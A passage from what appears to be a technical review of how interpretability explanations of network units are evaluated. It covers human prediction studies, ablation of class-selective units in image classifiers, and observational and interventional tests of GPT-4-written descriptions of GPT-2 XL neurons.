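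Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images made by the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than participants who saw no images. However, all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named category such as "white shark". Once participants recognise a shark in the visualization, they only need to choose the copy in which the shark is visible. Units in the middle of a network don't have such names. The study also did not test whether MACO images help more than example photographs.

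### Predicting what a whole model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had already used edited inputs to test explanations of a whole model's predictions. One of the two networks they tested classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

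In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction. They then saw an edited version of the input and predicted the model's output for it. They did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction, so each participant served as their own control. Half of the edits left the prediction unchanged, and the model was right on half of the original inputs. This prevented participants from scoring well by always giving the same answer or by guessing the true label.

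Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's response to edits about 63% of the time. Only one of the five explanation methods clearly improved this figure, raising it by 9.5 points. It showed participants the learned example most similar to the input by the model's measure. Another method, LIME, which approximates the model near one input by weighting a few features, raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 points when Hase and Bansal combined the counterfactual test with a forward one. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at the 5% threshold they used.

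One of their examples shows how an explanation can be correct for the original input but not help predict the effect of an edit. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. Anchor, an explanation method that looks for conditions under which a prediction is very likely to stay the same, gave the presence of that word as the condition. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made a few other changes, and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so participants couldn't use it to tell what the model would predict without the word.

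Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that people who gave higher ratings predicted the model's behaviour better. These ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test.

In both experiments, people did well above chance without an explanation, and explanations often added little. But Hase and Bansal edited the input and measured the final output, so their test covers the whole network, and participants can pass it without knowing anything about individual units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same before-and-after design to models that answer questions about a text. The predictor sees the model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to another question about the same text, first without an explanation and then with one.

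### Later tests of what drives a unit

Most later human studies of units have gone back to unedited images. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), for example, uses crowd workers' answers to estimate how well a description of a neuron correlates with its activations. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) makes the recognition task more precise by choosing two image crops whose activations in the network are about equally similar to those of a third, although only one of the two activates the unit. This controls for some differences between photographs without editing them, but the two crops may still differ in several ways.

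Another experiment suggests that knowing what activates a unit doesn't tell people much about what suppresses it. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 participants saw images that strongly activate a feature and had difficulty picking out the image that suppresses it most. This matters for occlusion because covering something that suppresses a unit can raise its activation, and reference images that show only what excites the unit don't indicate when this will happen.

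Colin and colleagues ask participants to click on the part of a new photograph where they think an SAE feature is active. They score each click against a heatmap from RISE, a method that masks random parts of an image and measures the effect. Participants see unedited photographs, but their clicks indirectly predict the effects of occlusions. A click can also be more precise than a choice between two large patches.

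Scores for the six networks in the study ranged from 71 to 86 on a scale where 50 corresponds to clicking on a spot with an average heatmap value. People who have seen no explanation might score above 50 by clicking on the most prominent object. In the occlusion experiment, such people were 10 points above chance. Confidence was again a poor guide, since participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest score.

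### Predicting the effect of changing a unit

All of these tests concern what drives a unit. To test the other link, from the unit to the network's output, researchers would tell participants that a unit has been set to a certain value and ask them what happens to the output.

The closest study with human participants is *From Attribution to Action*, by Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026). Eight machine learning researchers and engineers used an interactive tool to investigate mistakes made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written across an image misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman changed the predicted occupation to a lower-status one. Participants first examined a list of SAE features and could then use a slider to set a feature's activation anywhere from zero to twice its original value.

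Six of the eight participants stated a causal hypothesis before they moved the slider. One, for example, expected that weakening a certain feature would change the prediction to "CEO", and it did. All eight corrected the model's mistakes, but one participant fixed the first task by trial and error, without working out what was wrong. The researchers recorded the participants' reasoning and whether they fixed the mistakes. They did not score how often predictions about a feature were right, or compare the participants with people who had seen no explanation.

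Even a high score would have been hard to interpret, because participants could predict the effect of removing a feature without understanding what the feature does. The tool showed an attribution value for each feature, which is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This value is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, so participants could base their predictions on it alone. Hase and Bansal avoided a similar problem in their forward test by using different inputs for the explanations and the questions.

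Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects users. One asked 12 people to assess a tool for exploring concepts in language models, and the other asked 190 people to rate the emotions in text from a steered model. Neither tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention.

The evaluation protocol in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, doesn't include such a test either. For human evaluation, it recommends that people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, find the causes of its errors, propose fixes, and write explanations that researchers can check for agreement. It defines the usefulness of an explanation as

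P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation),

which for feature visualizations in the occlusion experiment is 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. The survey also recommends ablations and interchange interventions, but as tests that researchers run on the network, with no human predictions involved. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which people predict the effect of changing a unit and researchers score their answers against a no-explanation control.

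Researchers have tried a similar test with language models in place of people. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to predict how adding a given feature at a certain layer would affect its own output or another model's. The correct answer is either that the output stays the same or that it changes to a particular text, and researchers can check it by carrying out the intervention.

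A human version would need explanations that cover a unit's effects. In the toy network, units u and v both respond to dogs' eyes, so the explanation "dog eye" is equally accurate for both. Suppose a participant sees a photograph of a dog with visible eyes and has to predict, for each unit, whether setting it to zero will lower the output. The correct answer is no for u and yes for v. A participant who knows only what the units respond to has no reason to answer differently for the two, and will be right exactly half the time if they give the same answer for both.

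## Deleting selective units from image classifiers

Units u and v in the toy network have identical activations, but only v affects the output. That network is contrived, and in a real network a unit's activations might still predict its importance. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested this on image classifiers. They calculated how selective each unit was for one class of image, which is a passive measure, and then removed units to see how much the network's performance dropped. The results seemed to conflict, partly because the groups measured the drop in different ways.

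### The selectivity index

Many earlier studies had drawn attention to units that respond mainly to one class or concept, and it was natural to assume that such units do more of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

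Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation on the other classes. Suppose a unit in a ten-class network averages 2.4 on images of ships and 0.6 on the other nine classes. Its index is (2.4 − 0.6) / (2.4 + 0.6) = 0.6. The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

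A unit with a low selectivity index can still be informative. A unit with an activation of 2 on five of the ten classes and 0 on the rest would rule out half the possible answers, but its index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which captures this kind of information, and got similar results.

### Selectivity and overall performance

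Morcos and colleagues studied a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the network's loss on test images. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. Setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their averages.

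In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

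Morcos and colleagues conclude that selective units may even harm performance, and that studying a network through these units, or through synthetic images that activate them, may be misleading. They also note that they measured selectivity only for whole classes, so a unit with a low selectivity index can still respond to a specific feature, such as wheels, that many classes share.

### Scoring each class separately

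Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but also recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on either ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, or Places, which has 365 scene classes.

One unit in the fifth layer of AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the 0.2-point overall drop, since their losses averaged over all 365 classes come to (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points.

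Average accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single class. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, with 50 test images in each. Deleting one selective unit makes it misclassify five more images, all in the same class, while deleting one broadly responsive unit makes it misclassify 50 more, one in each of 50 classes.

| Unit removed | Classes affected | Largest drop in any class | Drop in the mean over 1,000 classes |
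|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 1 | 10 points | 0.01 points |
| Broadly responsive | 50 | 2 points | 0.1 points |

The broadly responsive unit is ten times as important as the selective unit when measured by the mean drop in accuracy across classes, but the selective unit is five times as important when measured by the largest drop in any class. If removing the selective unit also happened to correct five images in other classes, overall accuracy wouldn't change. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on some classes rose slightly when they removed a unit.

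For more than half of the units in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

With 365 classes, the largest drop could be large by chance, even if removing a unit only added noise. To check this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. This caused smaller worst-class drops than removing single units, so the damage from removing a unit isn't just the effect of removing any direction from the layer.

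They also found that more selective units caused larger worst-class drops, but smaller drops in overall accuracy. The second finding agrees with the earlier study. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accept the first but describe it as relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in size. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, they write, and many were unimportant. (Barrett and Morcos were also authors of the original study.)

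Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class loses the most accuracy when a unit is deleted. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. It was right for 38% of the units in two networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

Scoring by class is also a better test of a unit's description. "Responds to beds" suggests that deleting the unit will lower accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, which the experiment could have proved wrong. The description doesn't predict any particular change in average accuracy over 365 kinds of scene. The test still doesn't establish that beds cause the unit to activate.

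### Removing many units at once

If two units always have the same activation, removing either one may do little harm because the other still carries the information. Selective units could therefore look unimportant when removed one at a time but be important as a group. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, dealt with this by ranking the units and removing more and more of them in that order. They trained dozens of small fully connected networks for each setting.

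One of their rankings uses another measure of selectivity:

max over y of D_KL( P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T) )

Here T is whether the unit is on or off, and Y is the class of the image. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. A unit scores highly if it behaves very differently on at least one class than on images in general.

As in the original study, selectivity was a poor guide to importance when Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units in a network together. When they ranked units within each layer separately, removing the most selective units usually did more damage than removing random ones. This held for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for any negative input, but the relationship was weak for another common type of unit and for networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations.

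Amjad and colleagues explain the difference between the two rankings as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, but these layers are also more redundant, so removing units from them does less damage. In one late layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 units before the network could no longer classify images, although 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

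Combining layers can't fully explain the original result, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately and found either a negative relationship or none. But they removed units one at a time when they tested selectivity, and their convolutional networks used batch normalization, so redundancy and the training method may explain some of the disagreement.

Selectivity can fail to identify the units a network needs, even when units are removed cumulatively. Suppose there are two classes, and an image belongs to the first exactly when one of two units is on and the other is off. Each unit can be on equally often for both classes, which gives it a selectivity of zero, but the network needs both units to tell the classes apart.

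### Deletions that improve a network

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found that a network can do slightly better without some of its selective units. They removed units one at a time from two late layers, each with 4,096 units, in each of two networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19.

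Removing a unit typically did slight harm, raising the loss by a median of 0.053% in the earlier of the two AlexNet layers. But in this layer, the correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less, and removing some of them lowered it. Simpson's paradox across layers can't explain this correlation because all of these units are in one layer. In the next layer, the correlation was only −0.09.

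In the earlier layer, 597 units had above-median selectivity and lowered the loss when removed. They made up about three in ten of the more selective half, so most selective units were not harmful even by this measure. For these units, removal raised the loss on the unit's preferred category and lowered it on the others. The lower loss on the other categories is expected, because Kanda and colleagues chose units whose removal lowered the total loss. The higher loss on the preferred category is more informative, and it fits the results for AlexNet's bed unit.

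The improvements were also very small. In one example, deleting a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051%. The researchers measured loss on the five photographs per category that the networks handled best, so changes of this size probably altered few answers, if any. When they removed many units at once, the networks that kept a mix of selective and unselective units did best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selective units are useless.

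### Training against selectivity

In all of these experiments, researchers removed units after training, when the network's other weights had already adapted to them. A drop in accuracy shows that this network relies on the unit, but a network that had never developed such a unit might have done just as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, another unit may carry the same information. Ablation therefore can't establish whether a network needs to develop selective units.

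To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · μ_SI

Here μ_SI is the average selectivity index of the network's units, excluding the output layer. A positive α rewards selectivity, while a negative α penalises it, forcing the network to learn the task with less of it.

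In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with an α of −1 lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12 and returned accuracy to about its original level. Reducing the index below 0.10 made the network perform worse. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength they tried.

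Training might have moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units, which the penalty did not directly target. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that they were also less selective in the penalised networks, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the upper limit on selectivity barely changed. The networks may therefore still have had strongly class-selective directions close to the output, which matters if directions are more natural units than neurons.

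The experiment shows that these classifiers can do without much of the selectivity they normally learn. It is weak evidence of what a particular unit does in an ordinary network, because the penalty affects every unit and produces a different network. It may be possible to train an AlexNet without a bed unit, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues tested depended on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms.

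Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of suppressing selectivity depends on when in training it begins. They trained ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and intermediate layers from the start made the network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty at epoch 5 made little difference.

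Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units in these layers provide crude shortcuts early in training and are mostly leftovers by the end, although the researchers don't know how the early units help. Removing units at different stages of training gave similar results. In most of the network, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones, and the gap was wider later in training. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout training. The effect of removing selective units therefore depends on the layer and the stage of training, even within one network.

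### InterpScore

None of these studies tested whether the units that matter are also the ones people find easy to recognise. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) compares importance and ease of recognition for the same units. It is a master's thesis from EPFL in Lausanne, dated 29 August 2025, not a peer-reviewed paper. Gabriel Kreiman, who runs a laboratory at Harvard Medical School, supervised it.

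The thesis proposes a measure called InterpScore, the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- selectivity: how well the unit's activation separates images of a concept from other images;
- causal impact: how far the network's output moves when the unit is at zero or at twice its normal value;
- robustness: how stable the activation is when noise, shuffled patches or small adversarial changes alter an image that people can still recognise;
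- human consistency: how often people recognise the concept in images that activate the unit strongly, including synthetic ones.

Bocini calculated these scores for ten highly selective units in a version of CLIP, using judgements from 110 people for the human consistency score. All ten units scored 0.999 or 1.000 for selectivity, but their causal impact ranged from 0.084 for a mushroom unit to 0.310 for a fashion model unit, and their human consistency ranged from 0.204 for puppies to 0.871 for fire. Units with nearly the same selectivity can therefore differ a lot in their effect on the output.

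The thesis claims that the average of selectivity, causal impact and robustness predicts human consistency better than selectivity alone. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported rank correlation of 0.33 is not significant (p = 0.347) and recalculating it from the scores printed in the thesis gives only about 0.09. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the printed scores give about 0.02.

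Bocini reports a correlation of −0.196 between causal impact and human consistency, which matches the printed scores. With ten units, this is too small to distinguish from zero. The result shows no sign that more recognisable units have more effect on the output, but a test of ten units picked for their selectivity can't rule it out.

Two of the scores also measure less than their names suggest. For one, participants named what they saw in an image and didn't have to work out what a unit responds to. The other, causal impact, is the size of the change in the 640 numbers CLIP uses to represent the image, and this change can be large without changing any decision based on those numbers.

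### What selectivity predicts

Removing a single unit from a trained classifier is somewhat more likely to cause a large drop in accuracy on some class if the unit is highly selective, and its selectivity is a useful clue to which class. Selectivity is a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy, and in several networks removing the more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. It can be a better predictor of that loss when researchers remove many units from the same layer, but the evidence for this comes mainly from small fully connected networks. A researcher testing whether a unit selective for beds matters should first predict which classes will lose accuracy when it is removed, then measure the loss on those classes.

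## GPT-2 XL neuron explanations tested by observation and by intervention

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to describe one at a time. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored the descriptions automatically using passive measures. Another group then tested descriptions from the same set both on new sentences and by intervening on the neurons, so the two kinds of test can be compared fairly directly.

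### Explain, simulate, correlate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step method. In the first step, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and recorded a neuron's activation at every token. They then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron, such as "days of the week".

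Next comes simulation. GPT-4 sees the description and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The last step is to compare the predictions â with the real activations a, over all tokens in all the excerpts:

r = Σ (a − mean a)(â − mean â) / √[ Σ (a − mean a)² · Σ (â − mean â)² ]

This correlation is the simulation score. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they are no better than a constant guess. Half the excerpts used for scoring contain the neuron's highest activations, and the other half are random.

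OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the project covered all 307,200 neurons. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. They also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, the level at which Bills and colleagues judged that a description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

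### Replacing the neuron with its simulation

Bills and colleagues also checked the simulation score with an intervention. While GPT-2 XL processed a text, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. The procedure resembles an ablation, except the substituted value comes from the simulator. If the output barely changes, the simulated activations can replace the real ones.

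The correlation treats equally large errors the same at every token, even though some affect the rest of the network much more than others. The replacement test penalises those errors more heavily.

But the test doesn't establish that the neuron carries the concept in its description. It compares two versions of the same pattern of activity, so a perfect simulation leaves the output unchanged whatever the neuron does. In the toy network, the label "dog face" is wrong for unit v, which responds to eyes. But the activations that "dog face" predicts differ from v's actual activations on only two of the 100 images, so substituting them would preserve the output on the other 98. For unit u, which has no effect on the output, any label would preserve the output on all 100.

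Testing the concept itself would require setting the neuron to the value it would have if the concept were different (such as another year or city) and checking whether the output changes to match.

### Sentences chosen to test the description

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call the intervention mode, on GPT-2 XL. They also ran a stricter test, the observational mode, which changes nothing in the network.

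In the observational mode, a description E is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits E and on no others. For each neuron, Huang and colleagues built two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the description. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed the ones that were wrong or ambiguous.

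They then calculated two rates:

precision = (strings that fit E and activate the neuron) / (strings that fit E)

recall = (strings that fit E and activate the neuron) / (strings that activate the neuron)

Low precision means that the description covers things the neuron ignores. Low recall means that the neuron responds to things the description leaves out.

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and the average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero, so the descriptions were informative. But on average, neurons did not activate on about a third of the strings that fitted their descriptions, and about half of the strings that activated them did not fit.

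The recall figure is somewhat harsh because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, while Bills and colleagues claimed only to describe what activates a neuron most. But the errors were often systematic. One neuron with the description "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it did not activate on days of the week that did not follow "on". Its activation apparently depended on the preposition, which GPT-4's description left out.

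Another neuron had the description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues took sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and replaced the adjective with an opposite, such as "drastic". The neuron's activations had a similar distribution on both versions, which suggests that it responds to adjectives of size or importance in general. This test is in the observational part of the paper, but it is an intervention on the input. Among 100 descriptions with recall errors that the researchers inspected by hand, at least six had the same problem of leaving out opposites.

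Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1. All of these neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range will usually be weak, so this result doesn't prove that the score is useless overall. Within that range, though, a description with a score of 0.95 was no more likely to have a high F1 than one with 0.82.

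Some descriptions are too vague to test properly, because the tester first has to decide what they predict. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30% of all descriptions contain the phrase "related to".

### A neuron that activates only on "2000"

A description can be half wrong and still have a perfect simulation score. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score comes from ten excerpts: five with the neuron's highest activations, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. To reveal the mistake, a random excerpt would have to contain "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts do, the probability that at least one of the five does is

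1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.05%. The sample would need about 6,900 random excerpts to have a 50% chance of including "2001".

This calculation leaves out the five top excerpts, and a text that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too. Even then, the mistake would barely lower the score. The ten excerpts have 64 tokens each, or 640 in total. If "2000" appears once in each top excerpt, always with the same activation, and "2001" appears once in the whole sample, then the neuron is active on five tokens and the simulator predicts activity on those five and one other. The correlation is still 0.91. If "2001" appears twice, the correlation is 0.84, which would still put the neuron among the best-explained 0.6%.

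The precision test reveals the mistake because its examples come from the description. About half of the test sentences will contain "2001", and the neuron won't activate on any of them, so precision will be about 0.5. This improvement comes from choosing better inputs, without any intervention.

Random samples can also miss cases that a description leaves out. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation set will probably contain neither, and then it cannot test any description of the feature.

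### Scores that depend on the sample

The score may change depending on which ten excerpts are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this variation using SAE features from two language models. They repeated the scoring while changing one choice at a time: the source of the text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions.

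For each choice they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the choice changes. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor, and an estimate at or below zero means that there is no sign of stable differences at all. The results for the simulation score were:

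| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference, which suggests that the score depends on what the description means. But a new random draw from the same text changed how the features ranked. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict. This instability is hard to see in the average score over all the features, which stayed much steadier than the scores of individual features.

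van der Ben and colleagues also tested detection, in which a model says whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. It was the most stable of the four measures they tried, but its ICC across random draws was still only 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of autoencoder did, on every measure and for both models. The study used one layer per model and a single model as scorer, and it did not test GPT-2 XL neurons.

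If GPT-2 XL's scores are anywhere near as noisy, this may partly explain the low precision and recall that Huang and colleagues found. They sampled from the top 0.6% of a very large set of scores. When scores are noisy, the highest ones belong disproportionately to neurons whose excerpts happened to raise their scores, and these neurons tend to do worse when tested on different sentences.

Another weakness is that simple rules that ignore the description can outscore a language model that reads it, as Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five top excerpts before the others. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted "active" for every token in the first five excerpts and "inactive" everywhere else. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations,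 which used the descriptions.

GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used this shortcut, and Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. The comparison is still informative about the score. Part of it depends on telling active excerpts from inactive ones, and part on picking out the right tokens within an excerpt. A predictor that knows each excerpt's average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would score

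η = √(variance between excerpts / total variance),

which averaged 0.288 for these neurons. So a simulator could beat GPT-4's average without knowing which word in an excerpt activates the neuron.

The shortcuts are stronger in a newer test called fuzzing, which marks some of the tokens in an excerpt and asks a model whether they fit the description. Chen sampled 500 features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features and stores many fuzzing results. In 91% of the excerpts that activate a feature, the activation is highest exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive excerpts) of 0.979, while the language models reached 0.838.

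Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks on inactive excerpts are instead placed at random, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 and its lead is no longer statistically significant. A rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their position, reaches an accuracy of 0.969.

Chen did not find that the shortcuts had misled anyone about which features are better explained. For 49 features, Chen compared the scores of Jev, a commercial model, on Neuronpedia's excerpts with its scores on new excerpts cut at random positions, where a rule based on position scores almost nothing. The rank correlation was 0.73. On the new excerpts, Jev averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions. The level of a score is harder to interpret than the ranking, and Chen recommends publishing each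 score next to the best one that a rule can get without the description.

### Swapping one value between two prompts

Even an accurate passive score measures only how well an explanation describes what activates the neuron. In the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether the neuron carries the concept from the prompt to the answer.

They illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after Y is", where the right answer is Y + 1. Take a neuron with the description "years" and two versions of the prompt:

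1. Run GPT-2 XL on the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and save the neuron's activation, z.
2. Run it on the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but overwrite the neuron's activation with z.
3. Read off the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not determine the year in this task.

In general, write M(s) for the model's run on a source prompt s, M_{a←z}(b) for its run on a base prompt b with neuron a set to z, and τ for the function that reads off the answer. The description passes if, for every pair of prompts,

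τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s)).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of pairs for which this holds. It is a demanding standard because the answer has to change to one particular value. An ablation would show only that the neuron affects the answer in some way, which could happen if removing it disrupted the model's processing.

The experiment used 12 other tasks, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. These concepts cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. One location task was to complete "The capital of Canada is", and one number task was to convert miles to kilometres. For every task, the researchers first checked that GPT-2 XL gave the right answers without intervention. They then tested 256 pairs of prompts.

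They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, because a network may spread a concept over many neurons. They ranked the neurons and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. There were three ways of choosing which neurons came first:

- at random;
- by GPT-4's explanation score for the concept;
- by token-activation correlation, which favours neurons that are active on tokens that express the concept and inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts.

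Choosing neurons by token-activation correlation gave far higher IIA than either of the other methods. Choosing by explanation score did about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it beat random choice but remained far below the correlation. For someone who wants to edit how a model handles locations, GPT-4's descriptions would be about as useful for finding the right neurons as random choice.

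However, the method that worked best, token-activation correlation, was also observational, since it uses only recorded activations. The intervention therefore showed that recorded activations can be used to find neurons that matter, although another passive measure failed to find them.

The comparison favours the correlation, which ranks neurons by their activity on the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from excerpts of ordinary text, without information about the tasks. The explanation score may also have failed partly because it is noisy. Ranking neurons by a noisy score gives a nearly random order even if the descriptions are good.

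In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In the middle and later layers, swapping neurons had an effect only when the researchers swapped them in several consecutive layers at once. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, and concluded that single neurons are probably not the best unit for understanding causal effects.

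A failed swap doesn't rule out that a single neuron contributes to the answer. Suppose ten neurons each contribute a tenth of the evidence about the year, and the model answers with whichever year has more evidence. Swapping any one neuron leaves nine tenths of the evidence for 2024, so the answer stays the same and each neuron's IIA is zero. Yet swapping any six together changes the answer every time. IIA measures only whether the final answer is the expected one, so it can miss small contributions.

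Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed tasks in which the neurons do carry their concepts. Two neurons described as "numerical values" might do different jobs, such as detecting a number and comparing two numbers, and a task that depends on one job won't reveal the other. They consider a single successful task strong evidence for a description, but think each failure only reduces confidence in it.

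The observational results also give some evidence that the concepts are spread across neurons. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of several neurons to predict whether a string fits a description. F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the one in question, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer. When a concept can be predicted this well from random neurons, finding it in a particular neuron is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron.

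### Encoded and used information

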